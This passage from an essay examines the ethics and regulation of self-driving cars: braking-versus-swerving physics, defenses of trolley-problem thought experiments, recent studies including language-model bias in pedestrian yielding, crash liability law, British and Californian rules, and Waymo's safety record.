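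To justify a swerve, the car would also need to know that the alternative was much better. But it might not see a third person standing behind two others, or be able to predict whether frightened children will jump back toward the sidewalk. Using facts such as criminal records would require constant access to private data. Davnall concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice, provided neither thing the car might hit is another vehicle on the road.

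That condition excludes Goodall's 2034 crash, where the alternative to hitting the man is hitting an empty car. For crashes involving several vehicles, Davnall claims only an "incomplete justification" for braking. In one of the hard cases, a tarpaulin blows in front of a car that has a truck close behind. Braking fully could cause the only serious collision.

Physics still matters in Goodall's story, in which the car has no time to brake but could swerve. The following idealized figures assume instant reactions and enough grip to brake or swerve at 8 meters per second squared. The last column gives the speed at which the car would hit the man if he fell at the shortest distance from which it could still swerve around him, and it braked instead.

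| Initial speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 m sideways | Impact speed with full braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 10 m | 22 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 20 m | 77 km/h |

At town speeds, swerving would rarely save a man whom hard braking would kill, although its advantage over braking grows if the car needs to move less than two meters. At 100 kilometers an hour, swerving could save him when braking would not. Davnall considers swerving at that speed absurdly risky because the car is so close to losing its grip. The 2034 case therefore works best on a fast road, where the designer would also have the best reason to forbid swerving.

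This gives the designer in Goodall's courtroom a better defense than the traffic law. The company could say that it chose straight-line braking for the whole fleet because swerving does more harm across all the emergencies its cars will face. The lawyer could reply that this car had already calculated that the swerve was possible. They would then be debating whether a car should depart from a sound general policy when its own data support an exception, which is a fair question that tire physics alone can't settle.

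### What the thought experiments are for

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) names Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems* among recent challenges to trolley cases and answers four arguments for setting those cases aside.

Keeling argues that trolley cases can be relevant even if such crashes never happen, because a case doesn't have to occur to teach us something. No gas perfectly fits the ideal gas law, yet the law describes real gases well. Trolley cases similarly help isolate what matters morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd, and a self-driving car could stop the skid by accelerating into the rider and killing him. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do it. Most people would presumably say that it may brake instead, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, perhaps the difference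 between killing and letting die.

Another objection is that trolley cases have certain outcomes and driving does not. Keeling answers with the standard rule for decisions under risk, which tells the car to choose the action *a* that satisfies

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Here cr(ω) is the car's degree of belief that the world is in state ω, and u(x) is the moral value of the action's outcome in that state. Trolley cases don't help to determine cr, but they do help to settle u, which the calculation requires. Goodall's 2014 formula has the same two parts, with severity in place of value, and he called assigning the severities the main moral difficulty.

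The remaining objections concern how to use the answers to trolley problems. Engineers increasingly rely on neural networks, which don't follow explicit rules. Keeling concedes that trolley verdicts therefore can't be turned directly into crash software, but thinks a design team can still use the cases to work out what to care about. Another objection is that society should choose the values by some form of compromise. Keeling answers that public acceptance is necessary but does not make an immoral policy right.

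Most of this does not apply to Goodall, who had already recommended trolley cases for studying intuitions and catching bad rules. He complained that they crowd out everything else, and *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* concedes in a footnote that other questions, such as who is responsible for harm, need at least as much attention.

There is still real disagreement about whether one can first decide how good each outcome is and then add the probabilities. Davnall says no, using an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city building a stadium decides how much to spend on safety, not whether to trade a worker's life for entertainment, and the risk is part of that moral decision from the start. Goodall's small-car example supports the same view, since the passengers could object to the extra danger even if nobody ever hit them. Keeling could count unfair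 exposure to danger as part of an outcome, because the model defines outcomes very broadly. Even so, a trolley case in which someone is certain to die is a poor way to find out how much that exposure matters.

Others have since defended the cases. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares them to laboratory experiments and points out that the "problem" is to explain why our intuitions about two cases conflict, not to decide what to do in one of them. Paulo (2023), in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that direct analogies with the switch and footbridge cases can guide some crash decisions.

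Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who ran the 2016 surveys in Science, make the case to engineers in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019). They describe a car that only tries to avoid crashes as an "implicit" ethical agent. It does good by preventing casualties but cannot weigh one kind of harm against another, which it would need to do when every path is likely to hurt someone. They start from Germany's ethics code for self-driving cars, whose first two principles make safety the goal, rather than from Goodall's work.

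A bull bar is a rigid frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle in a collision and makes the impact worse for a pedestrian. Nobody who fits one chooses a victim, but across thousands of vehicles bull bars move injuries from one group to another. The comparison brings the trolley problem close to Goodall's lane-position example, since software that drives slightly nearer to cyclists could have the same effect with no visible hardware. On this reading, trolley problems and risk distribution are the same subject at different scales. Bonnefon and colleagues are less persuasive about the car that has no answer, because braking hard by default is an answer, though a crude one.

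### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, presented two trolley-like cases to 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing self-driving cars. In one case, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, it must either hit a fallen boulder, killing its occupant, or mount the sidewalk, killing a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, for instance by adding people or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see whether the experts changed their opinions.

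Thirteen experts kept their opinion in both cases, eight changed it in both, and another eight changed it in only one. Eleven wavered, and six avoided answering. Seventeen cited the number of lives, ten the rules of the road, and ten who had taken on the risk or was responsible for it. Five considered whether the victims were good people, and three insisted on protecting the occupant. One expert refused to program a car to cross a double yellow line to hit someone in a lane where the car should not be. One of the six who avoided answering wanted a decision "based on risk distribution", which is close to Goodall's position.

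The interviews support Goodall's claim that trolley cases reveal people's principles and disagreements. The interviews can't show which principle experts rank highest, because Milford and colleagues varied the follow-up questions from person to person. They also don't show how any interviewee's employer programs its cars.

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on ordinary driving, reported in *Goodness behind a wheel*. In the first, 457 professional ethicists rated how acceptable a driver's conduct was, on a scale from 1 to 10. The stories involved a mother taking her child to school and a man taking a cat to the vet. The researchers varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed a traffic rule, and whether a minor collision followed. About half the ethicists read the stories and the rest watched video clips.

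| Difference in average rating | Text | Video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good instead of bad character | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeyed instead of broke the rule | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 (not significant) |

In the second experiment, 146 students watched clips on a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect on their personal ratings, at 3.27 points, compared with 0.88 for obeying the rule and 0.73 for avoiding a collision.

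People clearly make moral judgments about driving when no life is at stake, as Goodall argued. But all the drivers were human, and the bad ones were very bad, including an abusive parent, so the character result may not apply to software. The reversal in the middle row is more useful for the dispute. If ethicists prefer rule-breaking in a written story but rule-following in a video of the same story, designers should be wary of inferring the public's values from any single questionnaire, whether it is about trolleys or traffic lights. Cecchini and colleagues had no firm explanation for the reversal.

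Some developers want general-purpose language models to make driving decisions. In a third study, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would stop for everyone equally. Human drivers don't, and in American research they cite, Black pedestrians waited 32 percent longer for a car to yield. The team had an image-reading model describe photographs of real streets in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They checked the descriptions by hand, removed any mention of gender and kept 3,157. They then added a detail to each about the pedestrian's gender, age, ethnicity, disability or other characteristics, and left the rest unchanged.

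Three of the four language models stopped almost every time for most groups. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped for 92 percent of pedestrians when the text gave no gender, 61 percent of women, and 10 percent of people described as paralyzed. All four stopped less often for paralyzed pedestrians. Most of the differences for GPT-4o were not significant, and some of the significant ones were only half a percentage point.

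These were mostly small models, chosen partly because a car could run them on board, and they only answered written questions. The results show how a model could distribute risk unfairly in a decision as common as stopping at a crossing, without any engineer intending it, but they don't show that any car on the road discriminates. Yoldas and colleagues make Goodall's point when they note that yielding comes up far more often than trolley problems. Yet they found the bias with the method philosophers use in trolley problems, keeping a scene fixed and changing one fact about the person in the road.

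## Who answers for a crash, and by what standard?

Goodall's courtroom scene depends on his prediction that regulators and litigators will be able to hold self-driving cars to stricter standards than human drivers. He reasons that a self-driving car's records show how its software made a decision.

The conclusion needs further argument, because a court with good records still has to choose what to compare a decision with. The court can learn more about the decision from the records, but they can support a company's defense as easily as the case against it. A dashboard camera, for example, gives a jury a better view of a human driver's conduct without raising the standard of care.

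### Do courts ask human drivers why?

Goodall is wrong about the law when he claims that courts never ask why a driver acted as he did just before a crash. American courts have long had a rule for such moments, the sudden-emergency doctrine. A driver who faces an emergency he did not cause need not choose as well as someone with time to think, but he must react as a reasonably careful person might have in the same emergency.

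Suppose a driver swerves to miss a child and hits a cyclist. The jury would consider whether there was an emergency, whether the driver had created it by speeding or looking at a phone, and whether swerving was a reasonable response. The driver could testify about what she saw and why she swerved. Some states have dropped the separate jury instruction on emergencies because the reasonable-person standard already takes the circumstances into account, but juries there still judge whether the driver reacted reasonably.

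A narrower version of Goodall's point still holds, and it is a better argument for a stricter standard than the sensor records are. Juries make allowances for a panicked driver because she had no time to think. A company that wrote its rule for fallen pedestrians years before the crash has a much weaker claim to the same allowance, at least in emergencies it could have foreseen.

The reasonable robot would still be hard to define, and Goodall gives the idea only one sentence. If it means the best system on the road, every other company is negligent whenever its car does worse. If it means an average system, the standard depends on which companies are in the market. Where one company runs most of the cars, the test would compare that company with itself.

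Courts may not need the idea, because product liability law already covers much of it. A design is defective if the manufacturer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative, and one common test weighs a design's drawbacks against its benefits. In Goodall's 2034 lawsuit, the family could argue that software that allowed the car to cross the line was such an alternative. The company could reply that allowing this would cause worse crashes elsewhere.

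The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor have warned that this test could be too hard on manufacturers. No company can anticipate every situation its cars will meet, and the worst crashes will tend to be the ones it failed to anticipate. Marchant and Lindor fear liability costs could stop companies from developing cars that would be safer overall.

In Nilsson v. General Motors, an early American lawsuit, a motorcyclist said that a Chevrolet Bolt in self-driving mode had moved into his lane and knocked him down. He sued for negligence, arguing that the car had a duty to follow traffic law, much as a driver does. The parties settled, so no court decided what standard applied. Verdicts about driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot don't establish a standard for self-driving cars, because those systems require a driver to supervise them, and the jury has to consider the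 driver's conduct too.

### Designers, coders and the Ford Pinto

The subtitle of the Spectrum article predicts that the code "(and the coders)" will go on trial. A year later, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, cited the article as an example of the attention coders were getting, and argued that designers deserved more of it. They define a designer as someone with a say in higher-level decisions, such as whether a car will rely on its user to intervene, and a coder as someone who mostly implements what the designer specifies. They acknowledge that the distinction is not always sharp.

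The distinction is useful, but their complaint applies more to Goodall's subtitle than to his article. The witness in his story is the lead software designer, and the choices Goodall discusses are design choices too.

Borenstein and colleagues go further than Goodall on what designers owe the public before anyone sues. They start with the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose rear fuel tank made it notoriously dangerous in rear-end collisions. In 1981, the philosopher Richard De George argued that the engineers had to meet the safety standards of the time and that customers were entitled to know how safe the car was. But he thought engineers should not generally have to risk their careers by challenging their managers, and that regulators should have the main responsibility for correcting such problems.

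Borenstein and colleagues reject that last step because the Pinto met the rear-collision standards of its day and people still died. They expect standards to lag even further behind self-driving cars, whose faults may be harder to find. Investigators could identify the Pinto's fuel tank as the fault, but a self-driving car may fail because of how its many parts interact. They cite an estimate that a typical car has 100 million lines of code, about ten times as many as a fighter jet.

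Their alternative comes from "The Rules", a set of principles for computing professionals that Miller helped to write. Under the first rule, the people who design, develop or deploy a system are morally responsible for its foreseeable effects, and they share that responsibility with others, including people who knowingly use the system. The second rule is that this shared responsibility "is not a zero-sum game". If 500 engineers work on a car, each is responsible for whatever effects he or she could reasonably have foreseen, rather than for one five-hundredth of the total.

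This differs from how courts often divide damages, with shares that add up to 100 percent. The two are compatible because several people can each be fully to blame for the same failure even when a court splits the bill among them. The bigger limitation is that the rules determine who must answer but not what a good answer would be. Two designers might both foresee that a lane-position policy endangers people in small cars, and one might accept the policy while the other rejects it. Both would be responsible, and the rules provide no way to decide who was right.

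Borenstein and colleagues also want every company to show, in monitored trials on test tracks, that its cars will not make the roads less safe. They compare this with the trials required of drug companies. Track tests could expose bad behavior, including bad interactions between cars from competing brands, but they could not establish a death rate. Goodall calculated in 2014 that establishing one would take 300 million miles of driving.

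They support the proposal partly with crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, including a fatal one in May 2016. That evidence applies only partly to cars with no driver, because in some of the crashes the driver had trusted the system too much and stopped watching the road.

### Who should set the values?

In his Southampton talk, Goodall proposed a narrower job for engineers. They and other experts would estimate the probabilities of different outcomes (P in his 2014 formula), while elected officials, regulators and juries would decide how bad each outcome is (s). He labeled this division "in theory". An engineer may know how likely a skid is, but has no special authority to decide how many broken arms are as bad as a death.

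The US Department of Transportation had already set some of these values. It prices each grade of injury as a share of the value of a statistical life, which was $9.6 million in the version Goodall showed.

| Injury | Example | Share of the value of a statistical life | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Superficial cut | 0.3% | $28,800 |
| Moderate | Fractured breastbone | 4.7% | $451,200 |
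| Serious | Open fracture of the upper arm | 10.5% | $1.0 million |
| Severe | Perforated windpipe | 26.6% | $2.6 million |
| Critical | Ruptured liver with tissue loss | 59.3% | $5.7 million |

On this scale, about 333 minor injuries count as much as one death. A company that used these figures could at least say it had not invented them. But Goodall noted that cost-benefit analysis is meant for large, slow decisions and often needs human guidance.

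Listing the possible outcomes and valuing them are hard to separate in practice, because the choice of what to list already reflects a judgment about what matters. Google's lane-change patent, for example, included a penalty for interfering with a right turn but none for shifting danger onto someone else.

Juries are also an odd choice for setting values. They assess harm after a crash, one case at a time, but programmers must set the software's values before one happens. The past settlements that skewed the software in Goodall's low-income example also depend partly on what lawyers expect a jury to award.

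Borenstein and colleagues would presumably add that a designer who leaves the values to a regulator still shares responsibility for using them if she can foresee that they will produce a bad result. This doesn't rule out Goodall's division, but engineers would have to object when the numbers they receive produce indefensible results.

In the United States, federal officials mostly did not do their half of the work. The road-safety agency's 2016 guidelines left liability rules to the states, and its request that developers consider ethics lasted only until 2017. As a result, the companies that estimate the risks also had to decide how much each harm matters.

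### British and Californian law in 2026

British officials have taken on more of that work. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorize a self-driving car only if it can drive "safely and legally". The government must publish principles for judging safety, which must aim for a level at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk.

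The Act also comes very close to Goodall's question by allowing regulators to investigate "whether, how or why" a car committed a traffic infraction. To decide whether it did, they imagine a person in control of the car and ask whether that person would have committed an offense, assuming nothing can be proved about the person's state of mind. They then look to the company for the reasons.

Each authorized car must have a company responsible for ensuring that it continues to drive safely and legally. Regulators can fine that company or suspend the authorization. A person sitting at the controls while the car drives itself is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The government can also require the company to name an individual responsible for the information it gives regulators. This is closer to personal accountability than most of the scheme, but it covers honest reporting,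 not the design of the software.

Under a British law from 2018, an injured person can be compensated before anyone explains why the car acted as it did. The insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the crash Goodall imagines in 2034 had happened in Britain, the family might have received compensation without questioning a software designer, provided that the car counted as the cause of the accident.

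In June 2026, Britain's Department for Transport published its draft principles in *Automated vehicles*. Some respondents had called the human standard too low for machines so capable. The department considered a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver, but rejected it because nobody had defined one that could be measured and because it might delay cars that would save lives. For now, the department has declined to impose the superhuman standard that Goodall predicted.

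The draft principles do address his concern about risk distribution. One is that self-driving cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If regulators treat the people in small cars as a group, a company whose cars habitually moved toward small cars might have to explain why the added risk to those people was not disproportionate. The department left out explainability, which it plans to cover elsewhere in the rules.

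No court has yet applied any of this in deciding a case. The main regulatory part of the Act was not in force in June 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reported that the final principles would go to Parliament the following year.

California already has self-driving cars in commercial service, and its new rules are more practical. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that police could cite companies for moving violations by their cars. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the process, which took effect on July 1. An officer can leave a notice where the car's registration papers are kept, and the manufacturer must send it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought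 the driving was dangerous. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department then investigates and may restrict or revoke the company's permit if it can't fix the problem.

A notice is based on an alleged traffic violation, so Goodall's objection to relying on the law applies here too. A company could get a notice if its car crossed a double yellow line to save a fallen man, but might not if the car stayed in its lane and hit him. Officers "may" issue a notice, so they have discretion, and the company could explain the swerve to the department. Even so, a cautious company might find it easier to forbid such swerves.

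The rules also require a safety case, a documented argument that the car's hardware, software and operations are safe. This is the nearest Californian equivalent of Goodall's "thoughtful and defensible" answer, and companies must prepare it before a crash. The safety case is especially important because a company needs only 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for a light vehicle, far fewer than the 725,000 crash-free miles that Goodall thought necessary to show a lower crash rate than a human's.

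### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's own results look close to the 90 percent fall in crash rates that Goodall imagined. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company found its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that this meant 841 fewer injury crashes. Together, the figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where the company would have expected about 1,026 from human drivers.

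Independent research supports the direction of this result but found a smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, a reduction of 68 percent, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

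One company's lower rate is not a national fall in crashes. If self-driving cars drive a share *s* of all miles, and their crash rate is lower by a proportion *r* than that of the drivers they replace, then, with everything else unchanged,

$$\text{national fall in the crash rate} = s \times r$$

If self-driving cars matched Waymo's 82 percent reduction and drove a tenth of all miles, the national rate would fall by 8.2 percent. Even if they drove every mile, it would fall by 82 percent, not 90. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and all of Waymo's driverless miles total less than a hundredth of one percent of that.

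Those miles are not typical either. Waymo operated in 13 areas and used freeways in only five of them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its record can't show how its cars would do on rural roads or in a Minnesota winter, or how another company's cars would do.

Goodall has since worked on such comparisons himself. In research papers from 2021 onward, he examined which human crash rates make suitable benchmarks and compared how often other vehicles hit automated and human-driven cars from behind. In a study of Tesla's driver-assistance system, he adjusted for drivers' ages and for road type, because people use the system mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

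The choice of benchmark also matters legally. Beating the average driver is easier than matching a careful one, since distracted drivers are involved in 36 percent of American crashes, according to Goodall's Southampton figures. The British draft calls for comparisons with unimpaired, attentive, law-abiding drivers in similar places. It accepts that Waymo's results suggest better-than-average driving but treats them as specific to that operator.

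A good average safety record doesn't excuse a specific instance of bad driving. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The department didn't need a "reasonable robot" standard to identify the problem, because a careful human driver would have stopped for the police.
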